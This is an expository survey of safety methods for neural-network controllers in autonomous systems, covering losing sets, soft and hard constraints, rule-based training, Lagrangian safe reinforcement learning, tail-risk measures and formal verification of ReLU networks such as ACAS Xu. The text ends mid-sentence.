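# Trusted neural networks for safety-constrained autonomous control: constraints, verification and retraining

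## Neural networks as controllers, and what it means for one to be safe

A controller is the part of a machine that uses the machine's current condition to determine what it does next. In a car with adaptive cruise control, the controller sets the brakes or throttle based on the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is shrinking. Engineers traditionally derive a controller's rules from equations of motion, which is hard when the equations are nonlinear. They can instead use a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program tunes until the machine behaves well.

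The networks in this field are often small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve benchmark problems from a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. The network in the cruise-control problem has five layers of 20 neurons each. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the results and a constant. In the most commonly analyzed design, ReLU, it outputs this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Even for a network as small as the cruise-control one, nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether the car will ever hit the one in front.

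### The closed loop

The physical system under control is called the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers that describes it at any moment. For the car, the state is the gap and the closing speed. The controller π turns the state into an action, u = π(x). The plant responds according to its equations of motion, x' = f(x, u), where x' is the rate at which the state changes. The new state goes back into the controller, so the controller and plant form a closed loop.

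A digital controller reads the state, computes an action, and holds that action constant until the next reading. The time between readings, called the control period, is 0.1 s in the competition's cruise-control problem and up to 1 s in others. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write the loop as two alternating steps, u_k = N(x_{k−1}) for the network and x_k = P(x_{k−1}, u_k) for the plant. This form leaves out what happens between readings. A car closing on another at 20 m/s narrows the gap by 2 m in 0.1 s, so a safety requirement has to hold between readings as well as at them.

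Engineers train these networks in two main ways. The first is imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce a teacher's actions. In one benchmark, where a simple car model has to drive to a target, the teacher was a model predictive controller, which solves an optimization problem over the next several steps, carries out only the first action, and solves the problem again from the new state. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, usually in simulation, and the training program adjusts the weights to favor actions that earn more reward.

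In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained five cruise controllers by reinforcement learning. The controllers earned up to 10 points per step, with more for gentler actions. They lost 2,000 points for a collision and 800 for falling more than 200 m behind. After 200,000 training steps, each controller still collided in 12 to 33 percent of its 1,000 simulated runs.

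Any test would reveal failures that frequent, but rare ones can have almost no effect on the average score. After the researchers repaired them, the same controllers averaged about 3,900 points per run. If one run in a million ended in a crash, the average would fall by less than a hundredth of a point, even counting all the reward lost after the crash. Training also does little to correct rare failures, because states that seldom occur have little effect on the weights. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes a network that steered an airship through wind. The network performed very well on average, and only verification revealed that it was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

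### Unsafe, losing and invariant sets

Suppose a car is closing on a vehicle ahead that moves at constant speed. The gap is p, the closing speed is v = 20 m/s, and the brakes can reduce the closing speed by b = 5 m/s every second. The safety constraint is that the gap stays positive, so the unsafe set consists of the states with p ≤ 0.

Under full braking, the closing speed reaches zero after v/b = 4 s. In that time the gap shrinks by v²/(2b) = 20²/(2·5) = 40 m. A car 30 m behind at the same closing speed has not crashed, and all its sensors show a comfortable distance. But even if it brakes fully, it will collide 2 s later at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and any gentler action makes the impact harder. This state is in the losing set, which is the set of states from which no sequence of actions can avoid the unsafe set. For the car, the losing set consists of every state with p ≤ v²/(2b) while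 the gap is closing, together with the crashes themselves.

In robotics, the losing set is also called the region of inevitable collision. *Inevitable collision states* defines its members as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, whether the obstacles are fixed or moving. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle 2 m from a wall at 100 km/h. At low speed the losing set extends barely past the obstacle, but that margin grows with the square of the speed. At 40 m/s the car in the example needs 160 m to stop.

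Outside the losing set, the car can still avoid a collision by braking. Under full braking, the margin p − v²/(2b) stays constant while the gap closes, since both terms shrink at the same rate. A car that starts with a margin of 1 m therefore keeps it until the closing speed reaches zero. The states with a positive margin form an invariant set for the controller that always brakes, meaning that the closed loop never leaves the set once inside. Whether a set is invariant depends on the controller, and one that accelerates will soon drive the car out of this set. Kresse and colleagues therefore use the broader notion of a controlled invariant set, in which, from every state, at least one action keeps the system inside. The largest such set and the losing set together make up the whole state space. Their benchmark uses the same formula with relative braking of 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration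 of gravity. At that rate the car would need only 2 m to brake from a closing speed of 20 m/s, so the benchmark's distances do not carry over to a real road.

The example also shows why checking single actions is not enough. Suppose a rule rejects any action that leads to a collision within the next control period. The car is 41 m behind, closing at 20 m/s, and the network chooses to coast. The rule allows this because the gap a tenth of a second later is still 39 m. But 39 m is less than 40 m, so the car is now in the losing set. If the network keeps coasting, the rule first rejects an action when the gap is down to 1 m, twenty control periods after the last moment when full braking would have prevented a collision.

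A better rule would compare the state after each action with the losing set. Coasting for one period would then be allowed only from a gap above 42 m, and from 41 m the car would have to brake. This one-step check is sufficient if the losing set is known, but the set can be hard to find. For two cars on a straight road, it takes one line of algebra, but LaValle writes that for more general systems there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the set. He gives the example of a small airplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. A crash may have been unavoidable since the plane entered, even if every position inside is clear of rock.

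### Soft and hard constraints

A designer can make a controller's safety constraint soft or hard. With a soft constraint, training penalizes violations, as with the 2,000-point penalty for a collision, but the controller can still commit them. A hard constraint is built into the controller so that, under stated assumptions, it cannot be violated. For the car, a few lines of code between the network and the brakes could enforce a hard constraint by substituting full braking whenever the network's action would take the car into the losing set.

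*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) expresses each requirement as a function c that must not exceed zero. For a minimum gap of 5 m, c would be 5 − p, where p is the gap in metres. A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every step. A soft constraint requires only c ≤ ε, with a penalty that grows with the permitted excess ε. Another weak form limits the expected total of c over a run, and a controller can satisfy it by behaving well in most runs and very badly in a few. Between hard and soft, the paper places the probabilistic constraint, under which c ≤ 0 holds with at least a chosen probability at each step. Because that probability applies to each step separately, a controller that takes ten steps a second at 99.9 percent is allowed one violating step every 100 seconds on average.

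According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, but they need an accurate model and make the controller more cautious than necessary. The review recommends soft constraints for preferences, for exploration in simulation, and for violations the system can recover from, such as briefly exceeding a speed limit.

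A hard constraint is reliable only if the assumptions in its model hold. The braking code above assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows half as much, the car needs 80 m to brake, and the code intervenes about 40 m too late. The code also assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, but in the competition's cruise-control problem the lead car suddenly slows down.

### Three strengths of claim

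People may mean very different things when they call a controller safe. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) hold that safety-critical systems must be extensively validated and tested before certification and deployment. The methods for doing this support claims of different strengths. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers them roughly from weakest to strongest: searching for failures, estimating the probability of failure, and formally analyzing everything the system can do.

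The weakest safety claim is that tests have found no failures. Kresse and colleagues simulated a car driving past two obstacles 1,000 times and saw no unsafe behavior. They then computed a set guaranteed to contain every state the car could reach, and at the third control step it overlapped the unsafe set. Even with the 1,000 safe runs, they could not tell whether the runs had missed a rare crash or the computed set included unsafe states that the car could not reach.

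A bound on the failure probability is more informative. If 1,000 runs with independently drawn starting states produce no failure, the probability of failure is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) explain that such a statement combines a guarantee about the system with a degree of confidence that the random samples make the guarantee valid. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, apply the same arithmetic to roads. To show that a vehicle achieves a given mean distance between crashes, a test fleet must drive about three times that distance without a crash. The bound holds only for conditions drawn in the same way as the tests, so if the tests include few wet roads, it gives almost no information about failures on wet roads.

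The strongest claim is a proof that covers every state in a set, including states that no test would sample. What it guarantees depends on the specification, which states precisely what must be proved. In the competition's cruise-control problem, the lead car starts between 79 and 100 m ahead, both cars start within narrow ranges of speed, and the gap must stay above a safe distance for 5 s. A proof of this property does not cover what happens after 5 s. Teuber and colleagues object that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip, and they aim for proofs without a time limit. They also reject proofs about the network alone as evidence that the car is safe, unless the network's outputs are linked to the car's motion. A network can satisfy every condition on its outputs and the car can still crash if those conditions are inadequate.

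### Why the methods approximate

A verifier, the program that attempts such a proof, is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. A verifier can be sound but incomplete if, for example, it treats every speed between 15 and 25 m/s as 25 m/s, for which the stopping distance is 62.5 m. It will never pass a car that cannot stop in time, but it will also fail to prove that a car at 20 m/s with a 50 m gap can avoid a collision, even though the car can. Ordinary simulation is not sound, since a run that has not been tried may fail.

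Teuber and colleagues built a verifier that is both sound and complete for a large class of questions about a single pass through a network. No such verifier can exist in general for the closed loop over unlimited time. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Henzinger and others that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. This means no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether such a system will ever enter a given set of states.

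Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a control loop with a neural network reaches a bad state, even when the plant is simple. Their plant only copies the network's output into the next state. The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and the loop has a single starting state. The three numbers in the state represent the current line of a computer program and the values of two counters. Each pass through the network executes one instruction, which adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The loop reaches the bad state when the program reaches the line marked STOP. An algorithm that could always predict this could also tell whether any such program ever halts, which mathematicians have long known to be impossible.

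The obstacle is that the network runs an unlimited number of times. Checking a single pass through a ReLU network, with inputs and outputs described by linear constraints, is NP-complete, so it may be very slow but can always be completed. For some plants, including the linear models common in cruise control, Schilling and Zimmermann also give a procedure that will eventually find a bad state if one is reachable, but may run forever if the controller is safe.

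Practical verifiers therefore leave some cases undecided. Some stop at a time limit. Many compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones, so a safe controller will sometimes fail the check. A failed check alone does not show that the car can crash. Showing that requires a counterexample, a specific starting state from which the car does crash.

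## Putting safety rules into training

A safety proof can succeed only if the controller is safe, and ordinary training often fails to make it safe. Engineers can put the safety rule into training, so that it adjusts the weights to reduce violations as well as errors. The rule nearly always becomes a soft constraint, which makes violations rarer but still possible.

### The Trusted Neural Network

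*Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control* (Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) uses the term Trusted Neural Network for a network that satisfies the safety constraints critical to its application. Two of the authors had earlier worked on "trusted machine learning", in which engineers repair a trained model or its data so that the model meets a logical rule. The 2018 paper applies the rule during training instead. In one example, a self-driving car should not cross a double yellow line on a straight road. Ghosh and colleagues want such rules to hold even where the training data sometimes violate them.

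A network with weights w turns an input i into an output o′ = f(w, i). Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimize a loss ℓ(o, o′), a number that grows with the distance between the network's output and the correct output o. Ghosh and colleagues add a condition:

minimize ℓ(o, o′) over w, subject to o′ = f(w, i) and g(o′) ≤ 0.

The function g encodes the rule and is positive when the output breaks it. The rule is written as a hard constraint, but both training methods in the paper turn it into a penalty.

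One method uses a network that branches. Shared layers process the recent sensor readings and feed two further networks, which the paper calls heads. The data head also receives camera images and learns to reproduce the recorded steering and acceleration. The logic head makes its own steering prediction, and its loss depends on the safety rules as well as on the recorded steering. The training program adjusts all the layers together to minimize

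total loss = data loss + λ · logic loss,

where λ sets the importance of the logic head. The rules influence the data head indirectly, through the layers that the two heads share.

To reduce a violation, the training program needs to know which small changes to the weights would help. A rule that is simply true or false gives no such information, because most small changes leave the answer the same. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use Logic Tensor Networks, a 2016 method that gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. For the statement f(x) = c, the truth value is

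1 − ((f(x) − c)/δ)²,

where δ is the width of the range of possible outputs. It equals 1 when the two sides agree and falls smoothly as they move apart. For f(x) ≥ c only a shortfall counts, and the truth value is 1 − (min((f(x) − c)/δ, 0))².

The rules for the car apply near the edges of the track. Let s be the steering angle and θ the car's angle to the track.

- If the track position is below −0.75, the car is near the right edge and s − θ must be positive.
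- If the track position is above +0.75, the car is near the left edge and s − θ must be negative.

Both rules turn the car back toward the middle. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so δ = 2. Suppose the car is near the right edge and θ = 0.1, so the rule requires s to exceed 0.1. If the network steers toward the edge with s = −0.3, the rule has a truth value of 1 − (0.4/2)² = 0.96. The penalty for this serious mistake is only 0.04, and the gradient that corrects it shrinks as the violation gets smaller.

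A simplified version with one output, s, shows the effect on the trained network. If the recorded driver steered at −0.3 in this state, the training program minimizes (s + 0.3)² + λ((0.1 − s)/2)². The minimizing s falls short of the rule by 0.8/(2 + 0.5λ), which is 0.32 at λ = 1, about 0.015 at λ = 100, and above zero for every finite λ.

The rules also depend on the data because Ghosh and colleagues count a rule as satisfied if its condition never occurs in the recordings. The network would therefore learn nothing about the edges of the road from recordings of a careful driver who always stays in the middle.

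The other method in the paper has no logic head. It adds the constraint function directly to the loss, giving ℓ(o, o′) + λg(o′), and minimizes the sum by proximal gradient descent. Each update has two steps:

w_{t+1/2} = w_t − η_t ∂ℓ(w_t)

w_{t+1} = argmin_w ( ½‖w − w_{t+1/2}‖² + η_t λ g(w) )

The first step is ordinary gradient descent with step size η_t and does not use the rule. The second step reduces g while keeping the weights close to where the first step ended. Take a single weight that should not exceed 2, with g(w) = max(0, w − 2), and suppose the first step moves it to 2.5. If η_tλ is 0.1, the second step brings it back to 2.4. If η_tλ is 0.5 or more, the second step brings it back to exactly 2. In a neural network, g depends on all the weights through the outputs, so there is usually no formula for the second step. In that case, Ghosh and colleagues approximate it by backpropagation,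 the standard method for computing how the loss changes with each weight.

### What the first experiments measured

For the branching network, Ghosh and colleagues used TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, with no other cars on the road. A simple controller with a fixed target speed and track position drove on 10 tracks while the simulator recorded 17 frames per second. One dataset came from a single driving pattern, while the other covered more of the road because it had some randomness in settings such as the target position.

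They scored the network on its steering error and on a quantity they called danger. This adds up, over all recorded states near an edge, how far s − θ lies on the wrong side of zero:

danger = Σ_{near left edge} max(s − θ, 0) + Σ_{near right edge} max(θ − s, 0).

Ghosh and colleagues tested different values of λ using five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, five times over. Raising λ improved the results at first. On the simpler dataset, both the error and the danger of the data head fell. When λ was too high, training got worse, especially for the logic head, and on the more varied dataset the danger of the logic head rose. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest a very high λ for rules that need strict enforcement, but these results show that this can make training worse and increase danger.

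Both scores came from recorded data, and the network never drove the car. In a closed loop, its actions would have affected its next inputs, and small steering errors could have taken the car to states absent from the recordings. Even a danger score of zero would mean only that the network's steering near the edges had the right sign in the recorded states.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a smaller test of the penalized loss. A car drives in the left lane of a two-lane road, with five positions in each lane and an obstacle at the third position on the left. It should move right, pass the obstacle and return. The researchers generated imperfect training data in which the car took the best action 80 percent of the time and each of the two other actions 10 percent. The constraint forbade left turns from the left lane and right turns from the right lane, both of which hit the curb.

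Without the constraint, the network reproduced the mistakes in its data and gave the forbidden left turn at the starting position a probability of about 0.1. With the constraint and λ = 1, the probability fell to 0.0093. If the car sampled its actions from these probabilities, 100 such decisions would still give a 1 − (1 − 0.0093)^100 ≈ 61 percent chance of at least one forbidden turn. To bring that chance below 1 percent, training would have to cut the probability of each forbidden turn to about 0.0001. If the car instead always took the most probable action, the constraint would make no difference, because even a network that copied the data exactly, with 0.8 for the best action and 0.1 for the forbidden one, would never make the turn.

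In a final experiment on the driving data, training with the penalized loss reached a lower steering error in fewer updates. The recordings contained no dangerous steering to correct, so the result is stronger evidence that rules can speed up training than that they improve safety.

### Searching for violations during training

Ghosh and colleagues applied their rules to recorded states. A training program can also search for the inputs at which the network breaks a rule most badly, and train on those. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write the problem as

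minimize over w: λ · (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) · max_{x′ in P} (rule loss at x′),

where P is the region of inputs to which the rule applies. To approximate the maximum, the program starts from points in P and repeatedly moves them in the direction that makes the violation worse, pulling them back whenever they leave the region. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the violation at the points it found. To compute the rule loss, it uses a differentiable logic, a scheme that turns statements built from "and", "or" and comparisons into numbers that change smoothly with the network's output.

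They tested this on a network that steers a small gliding drone modeled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone should descend along a straight line, and the network controls it by shifting its center of mass. The network's output lies between 0.181 and 0.193. One rule requires an output of at least 0.187 when the drone is far above the line, which makes the drone pitch down.

The table gives results for four rules, first with ordinary training and then with training that uses a differentiable logic called DL2. "Random" is the percentage of randomly drawn inputs that satisfied the rule. "Searched" is the percentage of test points for which the rule still held at the worst input the researchers found nearby.

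| Rule | Training | Output error | Random | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | Ordinary | 0.00036 | 97% | 34% |
| | With rule | 0.00066 | 100% | 98% |
| Near the line at a suitable pitch: intermediate output | Ordinary | 0.00036 | 23% | 0% |
| | With rule | 0.00104 | 100% | 95% |
| Just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast: pitch up | Ordinary | 0.00036 | 0% | 0% |
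| | With rule | 0.00123 | 100% | 95% |
| Near the line: small input changes cause only small output changes | Ordinary | 0.00036 | 58% | 0% |
| | With rule | 0.00185 | 100% | 72% |

The ordinary network passed 97 percent of random tests of the first rule, but only 34 percent when the researchers searched for failures. Training with the rules greatly reduced the violations but increased the error from 3 percent of the output range to as much as 15 percent for the networks in the table. A search that finds no violation may also have missed one, and Flinkow and colleagues write that loss-based methods provide almost no formal guarantees. Other researchers build the constraint into the last layer of the network so no output can break it.

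A network can also satisfy a rule in a way its designers did not intend. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a handwritten-digit classifier that satisfied a rule about rotated images 100 percent of the time by spreading its probability over every digit except 9, without learning the digit the rule was supposed to teach. Similarly, a self-driving car can satisfy a rule against collisions by hardly moving.

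### Limits on expected cost

The methods so far need someone to choose the weight λ. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. The weight sets how heavily violations count against performance, but nobody knows in advance what level of violation it will produce. In one of their examples, a network had to use at most half of its connections, and finding a suitable fixed weight took seven complete training runs.

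Sometimes no fixed penalty weight λ gives the best solution that obeys the rule. Suppose x can be anywhere from 0 to π/2, the task loss is cos x, and the rule is sin x ≤ 0.5. The best permitted choice is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. The penalty method instead minimizes cos x + λ sin x. For any λ below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For any λ above 1, it is at x = 0, which obeys the rule but has a loss of 1. No value of λ gives x = π/6. Deep networks also have nonconvex loss functions, so a suitable λ may not exist for them either.

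In reinforcement learning, the usual alternative is to state the limit itself and let the training program adjust the weight. The formal model is a constrained Markov decision process. It has states, actions, probabilities for the next state, and a reward, like an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, but each step also has a cost c, such as 1 for every step spent in a hazard. The training program looks for a controller π that solves

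maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward of a run, J_C the expected total cost, and d the limit. Lagrangian methods combine the two into J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). While the program adjusts the controller to increase this quantity, it also updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

If the cost limit is 25 and the step size η is 0.01, an average cost of 40 over the latest runs raises λ by 0.15, so cost weighs more heavily in the next update. If the average falls to 15, λ drops by 0.10 and reward weighs relatively more. The designer sets the limit in the units of the cost, and the program adjusts how much weight cost gets relative to reward.

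The multiplier can only react to violations that have already happened. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a controller may break the constraint while λ is still adapting, and that physical systems often still need separate safeguards during training and use. λ also keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling, so the controller can become too cautious and then swing back. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports such oscillations in two Lagrangian methods trained on lane changes, overtaking and intersections. After violations, the multiplier grew quickly and made the controller updates very large. Even on the small cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped version of the multiplier update to reach the right answer.

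Penalties can also come from rules about sequences of events, which engineers write in temporal logic. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines such rules with a Lagrangian method and tests the result in the driving simulator CARLA. The collision rate was 0.143, 45 percent lower than with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but still far from zero. Another safe method in the comparison lasted 9,460 steps, but the car was almost stationary.

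### How the methods compare

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safety methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one task, the robot has to reach goals without touching hazards. In another, a walking robot has to keep some of its legs off the ground. Each controller trained for 500 million steps, and the researchers usually repeated the training ten times. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per run stayed below 25, and the safe method with the most reward won the task.

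| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe on | Tasks won (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier with a more responsive rule | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the unspent cost budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is exceeded | 71% | 8 |
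| FOCOPS | Restricts each update while bounding expected cost | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between improving reward and reducing cost | 58% | 3 |

The comparison between PPOCost and PPOLag supports the case against fixed weights. Both were safe on 88 percent of the easiest tasks, but PPOLag was safe on all of the hardest tasks and PPOCost on only 25 percent. PPOLag's safety came with low rewards, however, and it won only two tasks. The ranking by reward also depends on training settings. On a block-pushing task, changing one general setting raised the rewards of three methods, including PPOLag, from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

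Lagrangian methods have done less well in other experiments. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that two such methods stayed above the cost limit for long periods. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the same method will stay within a limit elsewhere.

### Rare disasters within an acceptable average

All these methods limit only the average cost, so they can allow a few very bad runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a controller that has no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, although one run in ten has four times the permitted cost. The multiplier update depends only on the average, so a controller with a cost of 10 in every run would produce the same λ.

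More seriously, a limit on average cost can allow crashes. Suppose a crash costs 2,000, the penalty Kresse and colleagues used in cruise-control training, and nothing else has a cost. A limit of 25 then allows one run in 80 to end in a crash. In theory, a limit of zero would forbid crashes, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically every run has zero cost. But the training program estimates the average from a finite number of runs. If it uses 10,000 runs between updates and the controller crashes once in a million runs, the estimate will almost always be zero and λ will not rise.

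Tetteh and Fleming therefore measured the average cost of the worst 10 percent of runs, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk. In the example above, it is 100. They applied this measure to five standard methods on navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the task used to test all five, a method called CPO met the usual criterion, with an average cost of 19. But the worst tenth of its runs had an average cost of 139, and its reward was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods. Across three navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

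The researchers then tried to bring the worst runs within the cost limit. One approach updated the multiplier using the costs of the worst recent runs instead of the average. Another gave the controller its remaining budget as an input. Across 38 training runs with four kinds of stronger constraint, the reward collapsed before the worst runs came within the limit. Results were much better on walking and running tasks, where the cost came from exceeding a speed limit. On three of the four tasks, the researchers' own method kept the worst tenth of runs within the cost limit in every training run.

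The difference is probably because a robot can run a little slower and still earn most of its reward. On the navigation tasks, safe runs were rare or earned almost nothing. On one task, only 7 percent of test runs with the researchers' method were safe. This explanation is tentative because most of the results come from three or fewer training runs, and all the successes are on one kind of task. The *CRAX* comparison measured only average cost, so the 96 percent for PPOLag could hide the same problem.

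### Why soft constraints remain useful

Despite these weaknesses, soft constraints are practical because the training program does not need the plant's equations of motion. A Lagrangian method only requires a measure of how much each run violated the safety rules, so engineers can use it with recorded data or with a simulator whose equations are too complicated to analyze. However, if the simulator models the brakes incorrectly, the controller will learn the wrong stopping distance.

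Soft constraints can also handle rules that conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) gives the example of a car that must keep its acceleration below a limit and must also stop for pedestrians. A car traveling at 15 m/s, 15 m from a pedestrian, must decelerate at 7.5 m/s² or more to stop in time. If the limit is 5 m/s², no action satisfies both rules, so a problem that treats both as hard constraints has no solution. In an ordinary Lagrangian method, the multipliers would then keep growing.

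Andrews and colleagues keep both rules but give them different priorities. During training, they shrink the penalty coefficient for the acceleration rule relative to the one for the pedestrian rule. They prove that, for convex problems, this method satisfies the pedestrian rule first, then breaks the acceleration rule as little as possible, and only then imitates the driver in the data. Neural-network training is not convex in the weights, so they tested the method on a simulated car. The driver in the training data hit the pedestrian in 18 percent of cases. A network trained with both rules at equal priority hit the pedestrian in 14 percent. A network trained only with the acceleration rule did so in 31 percent, because it could not brake hard enough. The network that put the pedestrian rule first had no collisions. The experiment used a simple car model on one track, but any car that meets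 a pedestrian too late to brake gently faces the same conflict.

Training with rules can also make a later proof easier, depending on how the loss represents the rule. For *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with several differentiable logics and then checked them with the verifier Marabou. One rule required that small changes to a picture never make the network confuse clothing with footwear. For networks trained with DL2, one of these logics, an automated search found no violation in 99.8 percent of cases, but Marabou proved the rule in only 31 percent. In another 37 percent, it reached its 30-second time limit without an answer. With the researchers' own logic, QLL, Marabou proved the rule in 87 percent of cases, while classification accuracy fell from 87 to 85 percent.

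A possible explanation comes from a simpler rule, which required the score of the correct class to stay above a threshold. This rule contained no "and" or "or", so the logics differed mainly in how their losses behaved once the network satisfied it. The DL2 loss is zero from that point on, so it no longer pushes the score up. The QLL loss keeps falling as the score rises above the threshold, so training builds up a margin. A verifier that over-approximates the network's outputs can then prove the rule despite some imprecision. Marabou proved the rule in 24 percent of cases for DL2 and 93 percent for QLL.

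QLL also lets training correct both violations when two rules are joined by "and". A strict "and" depends only on the larger violation, so training ignores the smaller one. QLL combines violations a and b as (1/p) · log(e^{pa} + e^{pb}), which approaches the larger violation as p grows. With p = 5 and violations of 0.3 and 0.1, about 73 percent of the correction goes to the larger violation and 27 percent to the smaller.

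Even with QLL, the results varied widely. Marabou proved that a rule about which faces of a die can be visible together held in only 15 percent of cases. On a stricter test with handwritten digits, networks trained with several older logics passed the search for violations more than 90 percent of the time, yet Marabou found violations in almost every case it checked. These figures do not transfer directly to controllers, because the networks were small image classifiers and the researchers describe the experiments as purely demonstrative.

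Training can also use the verifier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. These bounds change smoothly with the weights, so the training program can use them as a loss. The program can also split a region into smaller ones and train on those, where the bounds are tighter. Set-based training likewise works on sets of inputs instead of single points. According to the tutorial, training on the verifier's bounds can produce networks that are much easier to verify.

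## Proving what a network outputs over a range of inputs

A verifier such as Marabou works on a finished network. An engineer gives the verifier a range for each input and a condition on the output. The ranges together form a box, and the verifier tries to prove that the network meets the condition for every input in that box. For the cruise controller, the box might cover gaps of 41 to 45 m and closing speeds of 19 to 20 m/s, and the condition might be that the network brakes.

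Even this small box holds infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot check them all. Verifiers instead search for a counterexample, which here is an input in the box whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

### Two cases for every neuron

A ReLU neuron, which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z, is active when z is positive and inactive when it outputs zero. If every neuron's state were known, the network would reduce to one linear formula. Linear programming, a standard and fast method for problems made of linear inequalities, could then determine whether the property holds.

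Verification is difficult because a neuron can be active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others. With n such neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, each with its own linear formula. For 300 neurons, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Most of them never occur, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

The problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued this by building logic puzzles out of neurons. In these puzzles, each variable is true (1) or false (0), and each clause lists three variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. A single ReLU neuron can evaluate a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

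1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result is 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. Its output can reach n only if some assignment makes every clause true, so a verifier that determines whether the output can reach n also solves the puzzle.

The construction has a gap, because the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added neurons to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but these also allow 0.5. With every variable at 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, even if the puzzle has no solution. Having the network also compute x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x closes the gap. This value is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so a property that requires it to be zero allows only 0 and 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and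 showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

### The ACAS Xu networks

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but how hard verification is in practice depends on the networks people want to use. The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

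The original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As an early prototype of a replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs:

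- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

The network gives each advisory a score, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft. In that case, the network must not advise clear of conflict. The box is

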